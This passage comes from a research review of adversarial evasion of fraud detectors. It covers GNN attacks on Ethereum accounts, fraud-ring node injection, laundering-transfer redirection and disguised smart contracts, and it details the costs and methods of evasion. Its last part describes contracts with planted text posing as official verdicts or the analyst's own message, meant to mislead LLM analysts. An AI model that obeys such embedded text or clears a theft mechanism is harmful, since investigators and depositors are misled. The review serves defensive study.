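| 0.1 ETH to the old recipient | −0.38 ETH | 0 | −0.043 |
| 0.1 ETH to a new address | −0.38 ETH | 1 | −0.093 |
| 2 ETH to a new address | 0 | 1 | −0.070 |

The second payment looks best. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so a careful attacker would recompute the features exactly and run the model again before choosing the next payment. Every candidate is a payment the wallet can make, so the estimate already includes the side effects. In a real GNN, the attacker would also count the effect that passes through the new neighbour.

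Offenders often run several accounts, and a payment that makes one look less suspicious may make another look more so. Frankart and colleagues therefore add an objective for fraud rings that weights each account by its fraud probability, so the attacker focuses on the accounts most likely to keep the ring from evading detection. Suppose a detector gives two accounts fraud probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. One payment would lower the first by 0.10, and another would lower the second by 0.12. Without weighting, the attacker would choose the second payment. Multiplying each reduction by the account's current probability gives 0.09 for the first payment and 0.06 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first.

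This makes sense if investigators who find one member can follow the payments to the rest, but less sense if the first account would be caught regardless and the third could have escaped alone. A whole ring is also less likely to escape than a single account. If each account had a 78.4% chance of escaping, independently of the others, all five accounts in a ring would escape about 30% of the time.

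The 2026 attack was not the first on Ethereum graph detectors. Chen and colleagues had already disturbed the graphs around phishing addresses, and Wen and colleagues had simulated phishers who hide on purpose. The 2026 paper nevertheless calls the robustness of GNN fraud detectors against economically motivated attackers "entirely unexamined", and presents its method as the first adversarial framework tailored to the constraints on real blockchain transactions. The narrower claim, to be the first tailored to those constraints, is more plausible, because Chen and colleagues added payments that the phisher could not send, and Wen and colleagues attacked engineered features instead of a GNN.

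### Seven architectures, one dataset

Frankart and colleagues tested seven GNN architectures on a new dataset, ETHFRAUD-30K, which contains 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 Ethereum addresses.

The attack succeeded against GATv2 78.4% of the time, using only two or three transactions. GraphSAGE resisted 85.2% of attacks, which implies a success rate of about 15%, and also detected well, with an F1 score of 0.905. Frankart and colleagues call it Pareto optimal, meaning that no other architecture they tested beat it on detection or robustness without doing worse on the other.

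If both models had detected 90 of 100 offenders before the attack, GATv2 would detect about 19 afterwards and GraphSAGE about 77. A bank or exchange that compared the two only on unaltered data could easily miss this difference.

Frankart and colleagues suggest that sampling gives GraphSAGE more stable decision boundaries than attention does, but the toy graph gives some reason to doubt this. Averaged over many samples, a sampled mean equals the mean over all neighbours, so sampling does not reduce the average effect of an added account. The toy GraphSAGE was more robust than plain averaging because it kept half its weight on the wallet itself, and it would have been more robust even without sampling.

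Sampling makes the result of each check partly random. An attacker who adds one savings account to the toy wallet would escape a single check 40% of the time, but would escape five checks in a row, each with a fresh sample, only about 1% of the time. Randomness can also make a model look more robust than it is, because a gradient computed on one sample may point to a payment that has no effect on the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many samples. Testing GraphSAGE with only sampling turned off would show how much of its resistance comes from sampling.

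The result for attention fits the toy graph better. When a network can give one neighbour most of the weight, a single payment can outweigh a long history, which would explain why two or three payments were enough. Not every attention network is necessarily weak, since a designer could cap the weight of any one neighbour or reduce it for neighbours linked only by tiny transfers, though an attacker with capital could respond by sending larger transfers.

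### What evasion costs

Frankart and colleagues describe the cost of the two or three transactions as negligible compared with the proceeds of fraud. In Ethereum's own example, a plain transfer costs 0.0042 ETH, so three cost 0.0126 ETH. The address-poisoning thief who forwarded about 56 ETH would have spent about 0.02% of it on those fees. The example uses a gas price of 200 gwei. At 1 gwei, three transfers cost 0.000063 ETH.

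Under Kireev and colleagues' rule, an attacker proceeds only when the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a flagged account loses everything and an account that escapes detection keeps everything. With a 78.4% chance of success, the expected gain exceeds the cost of three transfers at the higher price once the account holds more than about 0.016 ETH, a threshold that would deter few phishers.

An attacker who pays a stranger loses the amount sent on top of the fee, although that amount can be tiny. Sending the money to another account the attacker owns avoids this loss, but that account needs a transaction history that the model associates with legitimate activity. Building one with twenty routine payments would cost 0.084 ETH in fees at the higher price and take as long as the period the history has to cover. The payment also permanently links the two accounts, so an investigator who later identifies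 one has a lead to the other.

Low fees also make GraphSAGE's resistance less useful to the defender. The 14 extra neighbours needed against the busy toy wallet would cost about 0.06 ETH, and a thief with 56 ETH could spend 1% of it on 133 transfers. A success rate measured with a handful of transactions is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who can afford a hundred could achieve, unless the model's score stops falling before then. The toy GraphSAGE's score does stop falling, because the wallet's own value keeps it above 0.4 however many savings accounts the launderer adds. But this floor is not above the alarm threshold, so it doesn't protect the defender.

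### Retraining and combining models

Adversarial training, the most common defence, improved architectures that learn how to aggregate by up to 53.6%, but made sampling-based models worse. GraphSAGE may therefore be a poor candidate for it, even though it was strong without it. By contrast, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* that adversarial training consistently helped on money-laundering graphs. Their attacker redirects existing payments instead of adding new ones, and they tested different architectures, so both results can be right.

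Attacks designed against one architecture often failed against another, which Frankart and colleagues take as a reason to combine several models in an ensemble. For example, GraphSAGE might still flag an account disguised to evade GATv2. However, an attacker who knows about both models can look for payments that lower both scores. Flagging every account that either model flags also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%. Zeng and colleagues had mixed results with an ensemble on payment data, which is another reason to test the combination under attack before relying on it.

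### How far the simulated attacker is from a real one

An attack guided by a model's gradients requires the model itself or a good substitute. Heijmans and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows the model and the true labels, which they describe as a worst case that gives a conservative estimate of robustness. The ledger is public, but a company's trained model usually isn't, and the limited transfer between architectures suggests that an offender who guesses the wrong one will often fail. With the real model, an attacker can test a payment before sending it. With a poor substitute, the attacker may discover the mistake only after the payment has become permanent.

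The simulation may understate some advantages that real offenders have. They can plan before the first theft, spread the money over new accounts and wait for the defender's reaction. An offender who can query a risk-scoring service could also run a greedy search like Wen and colleagues' without gradients.

Later payments can undo an evasion on graph data, as they can on tabular data. If the toy wallet evaded the detector that uses plain averaging and then traded with three more laundering wallets like the first four, its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 and the detector would flag it again. A single attack on a snapshot tests whether an account can escape one check, which is easier than staying hidden for months.

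The evidence for GATv2's weakness and GraphSAGE's strength also comes from one collection of 30,231 addresses, a tiny part of Ethereum. The ranking of architectures could change with different features, a different share of fraud or a different way of extracting the graph from the full ledger. Whether GNNs outperform simpler models is also unsettled. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) found that a random forest beat every GNN tested on a well-known set of Bitcoin transactions once data from the test period was excluded from training.

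A deployed detector would also change. Its operator could retrain it on newly discovered offenders, including those who had used the attack, and might learn to treat a sudden payment from a dormant savings account as a warning. Adversarial training tests one round of this process. The attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector at little expense, since three transfers cost 0.0126 ETH or less.

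## Experiments on fraud rings and money launderers who change their links

The simulated offenders on Ethereum sent new payments without changing their existing ones. Researchers have also tested fraud rings that add new accounts to the graph and link them to members, and launderers who redirect existing transfers to different recipients. On a ledger, a ring can add accounts at any time, but a launderer can redirect a transfer only before sending it.

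### Rings that add accounts

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) presents MonTi, an attack for fraud rings whose members all want to pass as harmless. The attack adds new nodes to the graph because editing existing links usually requires privileged access to a platform's data. The attacker can see the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and so designs the new nodes against a substitute model.

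The nodes in the three graphs are articles, reviews and insurance claims, not accounts. The averages in the table come from the full version of *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024).

| | News | Reviews | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,488 articles | 45,900 reviews | 122,792 claims |
| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Two nodes share a link if | several users tweeted both | they have the same author, or the same product and the same month or star rating | they meet criteria set by experts |
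| A ring is | fake articles tweeted by one user | fake reviews by one user, or of one product in one month | fraudulent claims grouped with the insurer's guidance |
| Average ring in the test set | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average nodes added per ring | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average links added per ring | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

The budget for new nodes depends on *B*, the number of ring members plus their direct neighbours:

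new nodes = ρ × min(B, average B), rounded, and at least 1

Choi and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 for news and reviews and 0.2 for insurance. A second formula limits the links per new node. Although these budgets are small compared with the whole graph, they are large for the ring, which adds three to five new nodes for each member it wants to hide.

### Generating all the features and links at once

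Most earlier attacks add nodes one at a time, give each the same number of links, and settle a node's features before its links. An early choice may therefore suit the later ones badly. MonTi makes all the choices together:

1. It scores the nodes within two steps of the ring and keeps up to 128 as candidates for new links.
2. It describes each ring member and candidate by its features, its number of links and the substitute model's internal representation of it. Each new node starts as random numbers.
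3. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, compares all these nodes with one another and updates their representations.
4. From the updated representations, MonTi computes each new node's features and a score for every link it could have.

Each new node gets its highest-scoring link to a ring member. The rest of the link budget goes to the highest-scoring remaining links anywhere. With three new nodes and a budget of seven links, for example, three links attach the new nodes to the ring, and the other four could all go to the same node.

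Training adjusts the transformer to minimise

average over ring members of max(fraud score − harmless score, 0)

The substitute model supplies both scores. A member that it already classifies as harmless contributes zero, so training concentrates on the others.

### Results against fraud-specific detectors

Choi and colleagues tested three GNNs designed to detect fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to use, partly by similarity, to limit the influence of camouflage. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels, so newly added nodes go into a separate, unlabelled group. The substitute model in the tests below was an ordinary graph convolutional network. Each cell gives the percentage of ring members missed before any attack, after the best earlier attack and after MonTi.

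| Detector | News | Reviews | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48, 61, 88 | 30, 35, 56 | 16, 18, 19 |
| PC-GNN | 56, 66, 89 | 59, 64, 94 | 16, 20, 20 |
| GAGA | 22, 26, 41 | 28, 29, 30 | 16, 23, 27 |

These percentages include fraud that the detector had missed before the attack. Among the members the detector had caught, MonTi's success rate was at least 78% against CARE-GNN on news, but may have been as low as 2% against GAGA on reviews. The insurance data has yes-or-no features, which leave the attacker fewer options.

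The attack worked even when the substitute was a poor detector. On the reviews, the substitute had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing, yet the attack designed on it made PC-GNN miss 94% of ring members. An attack designed on another copy of PC-GNN made it miss only 70%. Similarly, CARE-GNN missed 56% with the crude substitute and 32% with a copy of itself. This may be because the neighbour filters obstruct the gradients that the attack needs. A platform that tested CARE-GNN only by attacking it directly would have seen misses rise from 30% to 32% and might have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

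Choi and colleagues also report that large rings are more dangerous. In the news data, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misses from 48% to 59% for rings with a *B* of 10 or less, and from 55% to 99% for those above 1,000. Large rings may well have more resources, and the budget formula gave them at least 50 new nodes each, compared with one for each small ring. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of ring size from that of the budget.

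Some of the nodes MonTi adds may be impossible to create. It keeps each numerical feature within the range found in the data, but does not check that an article with that combination of features could exist. One test replaced the generated features with those of randomly chosen real articles. CARE-GNN still missed 78% of ring members, compared with 89% under the full attack, so most of the damage to CARE-GNN did not depend on generated features. GAGA missed 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack and 22% before any attack.

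The links raise a similar problem because MonTi picks them individually, but a new review is automatically linked to every other review of the same product from the same month.

The attack had almost no effect on nodes outside the targeted ring, so a platform that monitored only overall accuracy would probably not notice it. Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors examine how a suspect's neighbourhood divides into groups, but they did not test this defence.

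### When a detector would do better without the graph

*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) compares graph-based detectors with versions of the same models that ignore links. In the attacks, fraudsters add or delete their own links, and the difficulty of each change depends on the type of link. In 58 of 90 combinations of dataset, model and attack scenario, the graph-based detector outperformed the version that ignores links before the attack but did worse than it afterwards.

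One of their datasets is the review data that Choi and colleagues used. In a scenario where links between reviews by the same user are easy to manipulate, the AUC of a GNN with separate weights for each type of link fell from 0.915 to 0.043, meaning it almost always ranked fake reviews as less suspicious than genuine ones. A neural network that did not use the graph scored 0.836 throughout.

As in the toy graph, an added neighbour matters most to an account that has few others. If the account has none, the new neighbour determines the whole average. In a dataset of listed companies, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent firms had no neighbours, depending on the type of link, and the graph models' performance collapsed under attack. A newly opened blockchain account is similarly vulnerable because it has few or no neighbours.

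A detector can ignore a type of link until an account has enough neighbours. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that this helps under certain conditions, but it improved results for only 2 of the 17 link types they tested. It also stops helping once the attacker can add enough neighbours to reach the minimum, which on a ledger may take only a few transfers.

The prices are assumptions, not estimates of what fraudsters pay. The attacker could change only links, so the attack could not affect models that don't use the graph. On Ethereum, a new payment also changes the account's own counts and totals, so ignoring the graph would not give the same protection.

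### Redirecting one transfer among several

Heijmans and colleagues attack simulated bank data in which over 91% of transfers are between pairs of accounts with more than one transfer in the same direction. The usual matrix of linked pairs cannot single out one of these transfers, so they use an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each transfer. Each column marks the sender with −1 and the recipient with 1.

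The table shows part of an example from the paper, in which account 0 pays account 1 three times. The last three columns show the same transfers while the attack is selecting their recipients.

| Account | Transfer 1 | Transfer 2 | Transfer 3 | Transfer 1, undecided | Transfer 2, undecided | Transfer 3, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
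| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The attack replaces the all-or-nothing choice of recipient with probabilities, which it can adjust by gradient descent because they vary smoothly. If *p* is the chance of redirecting a transfer, and *q* is the chance that a redirected transfer goes to a particular new recipient, the original recipient's entry is 1 − *p* and the new recipient's is *p* × *q*.

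After each step, a projection keeps the expected number of redirected transfers within the budget. In the example, the chances of redirection are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which add up to 1.5. With a budget of one transfer, the projection would lower each by about 0.17 to bring the total to 1.

In its last step, the attack uses the probabilities to draw a set of graphs, each within the budget, and keeps the one on which the detector performs worst. On a large network, the full table of probabilities would not fit in memory. One of the bank datasets has about 515,000 accounts and 5.1 million transfers, which makes 2.6 trillion combinations of transfer and recipient. The attack can instead work on a small random block of transfers and recipients, and periodically replace the half of those transfers that it is least likely to redirect.

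### Short cycles as a plausibility test

Launderers sometimes send money in a loop, so a sudden change in the number of loops could reveal tampering. Heijmans and colleagues penalise the attack for changing the number of two-step cycles (A pays B and B pays A) and three-step cycles. If *A* is a matrix recording which accounts have paid which, the counts are

two-step cycles = trace(A²) / 2 and three-step cycles = trace(A³) / 3

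The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, here counts the routes that return to their starting account. For longer cycles, the formula would also count routes that pass through an account twice, so the penalty covers only cycles of up to three steps.

A small penalty removed much of the change in cycle counts and reduced the attack's effect on PR-AUC by less than one percentage point. Larger penalties weakened the attack more but made it only slightly more plausible.

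The test covers only totals for the whole graph, so an attack could break a loop in one place and create one elsewhere without changing the totals. An investigator looking at the accounts in either place would see a difference. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor tracking other statistics might still notice the attack.

### Results on synthetic patterns

The first set of tests used artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The detector had to decide whether each account belonged to each of 11 patterns, such as a cycle or a fan of incoming payments. Redirecting 10% of the transfers lowered average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. Adversarial training kept it near 88% without noticeably reducing performance on unaltered graphs. Training against an attack that redirected only 0.5% of transfers gave most of the benefit.

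Some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be correct answers. The attack's objective compares predictions on the altered graph with the original labels, and the paper does not describe recalculating those labels. If a redirected transfer breaks an account's only five-step cycle, the account is no longer part of that pattern, and the detector is right not to flag it as such. Detection of five- and six-step cycles fell furthest, from near-perfect to below 60%, which fits this explanation because longer cycles have more links that can break. If the labels were out of date, adversarial training would also have taught the models to report some patterns that no longer existed.

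### The IBM anti-money-laundering benchmark

The second set of tests avoids this problem because each label applies to a transfer, and a redirected transfer still carries criminal money. The data comes from a simulator that Altman, Blanuša and colleagues built at IBM and described in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023). Simulated people and companies receive wages, buy goods and hold accounts at several banks. Some also earn money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion. The simulator tracks this money through every later payment, so the labels are complete, whereas real banks fail to detect much of the laundering they handle.

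The six public datasets each contain 5 million to 180 million transfers, of which roughly one in 800 to one in 1,950 is laundering. The simulator includes eight standard laundering patterns, such as cycles and payments that scatter across several accounts and then gather in one.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, argue that fixed patterns of this kind make detectors look more robust than they are. The criticism applies only partly to the IBM data, because in one of the largest datasets about four fifths of the laundering transfers follow none of the eight patterns and resemble ordinary payments, such as wages.

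Chen and Li's team also edited the laundering in the IBM data by adding intermediaries, splitting and merging accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. When feedback from a detector guided the edits, a GNN's average precision, a measure close to PR-AUC, fell from 0.64 to 0.51. It fell to 0.43 when the feedback came from a tree-based detector. Edits made without feedback slightly improved XGBoost's average precision, so changing the pattern does not always help the launderer. The team wanted to build a harder benchmark, and the results do not measure evasion of a detector already in use.

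### Launderers who redirect only their own transfers

In their main test on the IBM data, Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker redirect only laundering transfers, and only to "criminal accounts". The sender, amount and time stay the same. The attack is again white-box.

On the two datasets tested, redirecting up to half of the laundering transfers reduced PR-AUC by as much as a fifth of its original value. Redirecting 5% or fewer reduced it by less than 5%. In the dataset with more laundering, the test period has 1,611 laundering transfers, so 5% is about 80 and half is about 800. A few well-chosen changes therefore had little effect on overall detection, whereas two or three transactions were often enough to disguise an Ethereum account. These results use different measures, however, and PR-AUC can barely change even if a few launderers escape completely, because it covers all the laundering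 together.

Adversarial training worked well here too. After training against an attack that redirected 20% of laundering transfers, the detector's performance fell no further when the attacker redirected 50% of them than when the attacker redirected 20%. PR-AUC on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Heijmans and colleagues define "criminal accounts" broadly, which gives the attacker more freedom. They include every account that sends or receives at least one laundering transfer. In the simulator, a crime boss who pays wages with dirty money is laundering it, so the employees' accounts count as criminal. The attack can also send one launderer's money to an unrelated launderer. Neither the employees nor the unrelated launderer would necessarily give the money back.

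### Targeted and random redirection

Heijmans and colleagues compared their attack with one that redirects the same number of laundering transfers to criminal accounts at random. Random redirection did much less damage, so the detector copes fairly well with altered routes in general but has specific weaknesses that an attacker with full knowledge can find. A launderer who knows nothing about the detector would probably do no better than random redirection. The random results slightly overstate what such a launderer could achieve, because the researchers drew 50 random versions and kept the most damaging.

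The size of the gap depends on the model and the data. With a second GNN design, redirecting half of the laundering transfers lowered PR-AUC by about 24% on the dataset with less laundering, compared with 4% for random redirection. On the other dataset, the drops were 3% and 2%.

The gap also narrows when the attacker can redirect anyone's transfers to any account. An attacker who redirected 10% of all transfers reduced PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset, but random redirection reduced it by 19% to 64%. On the smaller high-laundering dataset, 10% is about 86,000 transfers, most of them between people with no connection to the launderer. Most of the drop in PR-AUC comes from changing the network on a scale that no launderer could manage.

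### Applying the results to a blockchain

None of these graphs contains real blockchain payments. The news, reviews and insurance claims are real but not payments. The IBM data is entirely simulated, including the 2% of transfers labeled "Bitcoin" in one large dataset.

MonTi's results would carry over to Ethereum only if a ring could produce the new accounts' features and links by sending transactions. At 0.0042 ETH per transfer, the average of 130 links in the insurance test would cost about 0.55 ETH, and the 2,356 in the news test about 9.9 ETH. At a gas price of 1 gwei, the 2,356 links would cost only about 0.05 ETH. The ring would also need to fund the payments from the new accounts, and every payment would alter features that MonTi sets separately.

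Redirecting payments is more constrained, because an account cannot spend money it has not received. Suppose A pays 10 ETH to B, which then pays 10 ETH to C. If the attack redirects the first payment to D, B may not have enough to pay C. The launderer would have to send the second payment from D instead, but this attack never changes a sender. A version for blockchains would have to reroute whole chains of payments and check every balance along the way.

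The simulated launderer also chooses recipients after seeing all the transfers in the test period, including those made after its own payments, whereas a real launderer has to commit to each payment before knowing what other account holders will do next.

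## Experiments on malicious smart contracts written to look harmless

An attacker who writes a smart contract controls every instruction in it until deployment, whereas a launderer shares a payment network with other users. The attacker can write many versions, test each one privately against any available detector, and publish only one that passes. The code cannot be changed after deployment, so a detector that improves later can still catch it.

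### One behaviour, many programs

The same behaviour can be programmed in many ways, whereas an account has only one correct value in each column of a table. Tran and Vo (2024), in *Impact of Code Transformation on Detection of Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, describe two programs with different instructions that always produce the same result. One uses an "if" statement to record "up" when a price has risen. The other uses a loop that checks the same condition, records "up" and stops after a single pass.

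An altered program is therefore valid if it still does the same job, which is harder to check than whether a total equals the sum of its parts. Tran and Vo list replacing a / b with 1 / (b / a) as an equivalent rewrite. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but the rewrite can fail in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, because Solidity drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 2, the original gives 3, while the rewrite first computes 2 / 6 as 0 and then fails because it divides 1 by 0. A contract with this error would still compile, which is what Tran and Vo checked.

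How much a contract needs disguise depends on its purpose. A vulnerable contract has an unintended flaw, which an honest author wants detectors to find. An exploiter contract steals by attacking flaws in other people's contracts, so it has to escape notice only until the attack. A deceptive contract is designed to steal from its own users, so it has to look safe for as long as they are depositing money.

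### Rewriting known flaws

Tran and Vo began with 272 snippets of vulnerable code covering seven types of flaw. They turned these into 674 snippets using seven kinds of rewrite, then inserted them into harmless contracts wherever the result would compile. They then ran three analysis tools. Slither examines code without running it, Mythril works through possible paths using symbols in place of actual inputs, and CrossFuzz runs the contract on many generated inputs.

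The main reported result is a miss rate of up to 100%. The paper's text gives this figure for Slither's detection of reentrancy, a flaw that lets a caller re-enter a function before it has finished, but the results table lists it under misuse of the field that records who started a transaction. Slither at first found nearly all 1,336 instances of that misuse, but it found none after a rewrite that passed the field's value through an extra variable. The most effective rewrite for reentrancy made Slither miss about 11% of instances.

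The 1,336 instances are copies of fewer than 50 snippets, so they count one weakness many times. Mythril had less room to get worse, because it missed 84% of the reentrancy flaws before any rewriting. It missed between 83% and 93% afterwards. These tools mostly follow fixed rules, so their developers can fix this kind of weakness by adding a rule.

### Detecting contracts that attack other contracts

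Detectors of exploiter contracts usually have only the bytecode to work from. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents FinDet, a detector built around a large language model (LLM). FinDet first uses fixed templates to turn the bytecode into English sentences, then traces whether anything an attacker controls can reach an operation that moves money. Finally, the LLM rates the contract six times, sometimes with a misleading hint, and each time divides 100% among four labels from "adversarial" to "benign".

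FinDet gives more weight to confident answers. If *p* is the probability given to each label, the weight is

1 / (H + 0.000001), where H = −Σ p log p

An answer that puts 97% on one label and 1% on each of the others gets about eight times the weight of one that puts 25% on each label. An answer that puts 100% on one label gets a weight of a million. One completely certain answer can therefore outweigh five more cautious ones, so a disguise might need to make only one of the six answers wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

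FinDet missed 8% of exploiter contracts, compared with 35% for Lookahead and 19% for Skyeye, two earlier detectors trained on labelled examples. But it wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless contracts, while the other two flagged 0.3% or fewer. At its false-alarm rate, FinDet would raise about 640 false alarms on the 13,210 newly deployed contracts that Liu and colleagues collected from one blockchain over ten days.

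The "obfuscation" test changes only one metadata field, which records whether a contract's author has published source code that matches the bytecode. Setting this field to "true" for every exploiter contract raised Lookahead's miss rate from 35% to 60% and Skyeye's from 19% to 21%. FinDet's miss rate did not change because FinDet does not read that field. The test does not change the contracts' code, so it gives no evidence that FinDet can recognise a disguised program.

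A more informative test excluded the type of attack being tested from the training data. Lookahead missed 66% and Skyeye 51%, while FinDet, which needs no training, missed 11%. Part of the gap may come from the small training sets, which had about 100 exploiter contracts, and FinDet's LLM may have been exposed to public reports of some of these attacks in pretraining. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FinDet can miss a contract that relies on code at another address to carry out the malicious actions.

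*SEASONED* (2025) presents a detector that turns bytecode into a graph of instructions. Links connect instructions that can run one after the other, use each other's results, or touch the same stored data. A graph neural network learns to separate the links that carry out the attack from the rest, then classifies the contract using both the whole graph and the attack portion. The dataset contains 359 exploiter contracts and 1,196 harmless ones. Lookahead and Skyeye missed 4% and 7% of these exploiter contracts, far fewer than in Liu and colleagues' tests, so miss rates from different datasets are hard to compare.

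The table shows recall under two attacks, for SEASONED and for the same type of GNN without the separation step.

| Change to the graph | SEASONED | Plain GNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99% |
| Number of instructions doubled at random, with ten links for each new one | 99% | 87% |
| 1% of links changed by an optimised attack | 89% | 57% |
| 3% of links changed by an optimised attack | 54% | 31% |
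| 5% of links changed by an optimised attack | 51% | 26% |

Random padding barely affected SEASONED, but a small number of well-chosen changes let half of the exploiter contracts through.

Both attacks edit the graph directly, and nobody wrote working contracts to match the altered graphs. The optimised attack can delete links that the exploit needs, which a real author could not do without breaking the exploit. But a real author can change far more than 5% of a program. Against real contracts, a defender could therefore do better or worse than the 51% figure suggests.

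### Contracts built to mislead an analyst

A police investigator who finds a suspicious contract needs an explanation as well as a label, and may ask an LLM for a first assessment. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tests how well this works when the contract's author has prepared for such an assessment. Schefold, who works for the state criminal police in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, contrasts the LLM's task with that of detectors such as PhishingHook, which classifies contracts from features of their opcodes (individual machine instructions).

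Schefold tested 22 LLMs from seven providers on 13 contracts that were written for the experiment and never deployed. Nine contain a disguised drain, a mechanism that lets a privileged party take the deposited money. Two contain an undisguised drain, and two are harmless. Schefold gave each model the bytecode of every contract five times with each of six prompts, and got 8,528 usable answers.

The LLMs identified the drain in 41% of answers about the undisguised contracts and 21% of answers about the deceptive ones. The next table groups the deceptive contracts by their main form of concealment.

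| Concealment | Answers that identified the drain | Share of those that called it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Forged audit text, with the theft spread over several functions | 49.4% | 63% |
| Planted text posing as an official verdict | 30.1% | 1% |
| Planted text posing as the analyst's own message | 28.4% | 0.5% |
| False statement of safety | 26.1% | 6% |
| Key details that appear only when the contract runs | 24.2% | 11% |
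| Encoded instructions, shorter version | 14.7% | 4% |
| Theft buried among many harmless functions | 10.6% | 23% |
| Theft spread over several functions, without the forged text | 3.5% | 17% |
| Encoded instructions, longer version | 2.3% | 13% |

Hiding malicious behavior in the program's structure worked much better than using misleading text. Detection averaged 11% for the five designs that relied only on structure, compared with 38% for the two that used false claims about safety.

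Deception explains only part of the 20-point gap in detection between disguised and undisguised contracts. The two undisguised contracts have the same drain, but one uses honest, descriptive names and the other has only generic messages. The LLMs identified the drain in 50% of answers about the first contract and 32% of answers about the second. The detection rate for the deceptive contracts was only 11 points lower than for the second contract.

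Schefold's 95% confidence interval for the gap, 17.2 to 22.8 points, also applies only to these 13 contracts. When the analysis allowed for variation between contracts, the gap was no longer statistically significant, because there were only two undisguised contracts for comparison.

Schefold tested whether the contracts work, but the tests carried out the full theft for only four of the nine deceptive designs. For the design that was hardest to detect, at 2.3%, they confirmed only that nobody but the owner can trigger the mechanism. The design with the false statement of safety cannot take standard tokens, though leaving it out changes the overall gap by less than a point. The design at 3.5% passed the full test, so at least one working theft contract escaped almost every LLM.

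### Describing the theft and calling it harmless

Adding forged audit text to a theft spread over several functions raised detection from 3.5% to 49.4%. The text describes the mechanism in order to excuse it, which gives the LLM a clue that the bytecode alone does not. But the LLM accepted the excuse in most of these answers.

Schefold calls this failure "rationalization" and compares two answers about the same contract. Both explain that a function sets every depositor's balance to zero and sends the whole pool of money to another address. One rates the contract's risk at 5, the maximum. The other rates it 2, describes the mechanism as an accounting pattern and cites the forged audit as a sign that the project is legitimate.

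The headline figures count both answers as detections because both identify the mechanism, but only the first would help an investigator. Of the 660 answers about this contract, 326 identified the drain and only 121 (18% of the total) treated it as a threat. Counting only answers that treat the mechanism as a threat lowers average detection across all nine deceptive contracts from 21% to about 17%.

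An answer that explains away a suspicious function may do more damage than one that overlooks it, because a reader who sees that the LLM examined the function and cleared it has less reason to look again. Six other LLMs rated a sample of answers before seeing the correct ones, and they rated the rationalizations as more convincing than the answers that had overlooked the drain.

A prompt with a checklist that demanded specific findings almost eliminated rationalization of the forged-audit contract. But it also led the LLMs to describe a nonexistent mechanism in 45 answers, compared with 2 to 9 under each of the other prompts. Across all the deceptive contracts, the best and worst prompts differed by only 3.2 points.

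Telling the LLM to ignore any instructions in the bytecode changed average detection by at most 1.2 percentage points. Of the 656 answers that missed the drain in the two contracts with planted messages, 292 quoted the planted text or named the trick. Schefold suggests that the planted text used up the LLM's attention. But detection on these two contracts was about 29%, close to the 32% for the undisguised contract with generic messages, so the planted text may have made little difference.

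### How far the results extend

Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus identified the drain in 73% and 76% of answers about deceptive contracts. Only three other LLMs exceeded 50%, and most of the LLMs tested were below 15%. All of them date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Schefold wrote the contracts with help from Claude Opus and revised the designs in response to the clues Opus detected. Opus still had the best detection results, so contracts adapted to one strong LLM deceived weaker ones even more often. Two further contracts written with a different company's LLM had detection rates of 44% and 37%, which suggests that the results do not depend entirely on Opus's role in the design.

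Other LLMs graded the answers, and their grades should be read with some caution. Schefold labelled 50 answers by hand, and the main grader agreed on 35 of them. On a simpler measure, the share of answers that named the function that triggers the drain fell from 52% on the undisguised contracts to 41% on the deceptive ones, a drop of 11 points instead of 20.

Risk ratings fell even less. The LLMs rated 90% of the undisguised contracts with drains 3 or more, and 83% of the deceptive ones. They also rated one harmless contract, whose owner has extensive powers but cannot take the deposits, 3 or more 69% of the time. An investigator who followed up every rating of 3 or more would catch most of the thefts but also pursue many innocent developers.

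The most important limit is that each LLM saw only raw bytecode and gave one answer, without tools or follow-up questions. In a smaller test with eight LLMs and eight contracts, the LLMs detected drains 42% of the time from bytecode and 98% of the time from source code. With source code, they identified the drain in the forged-audit contract in all 40 runs, although five answers still understated the risk. A scammer can avoid this scrutiny by not publishing the source code, but an investigator could use a decompiler to reconstruct readable code from the bytecode. The experiment did not test how much a decompiler would help.

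### Misleading comments in source code

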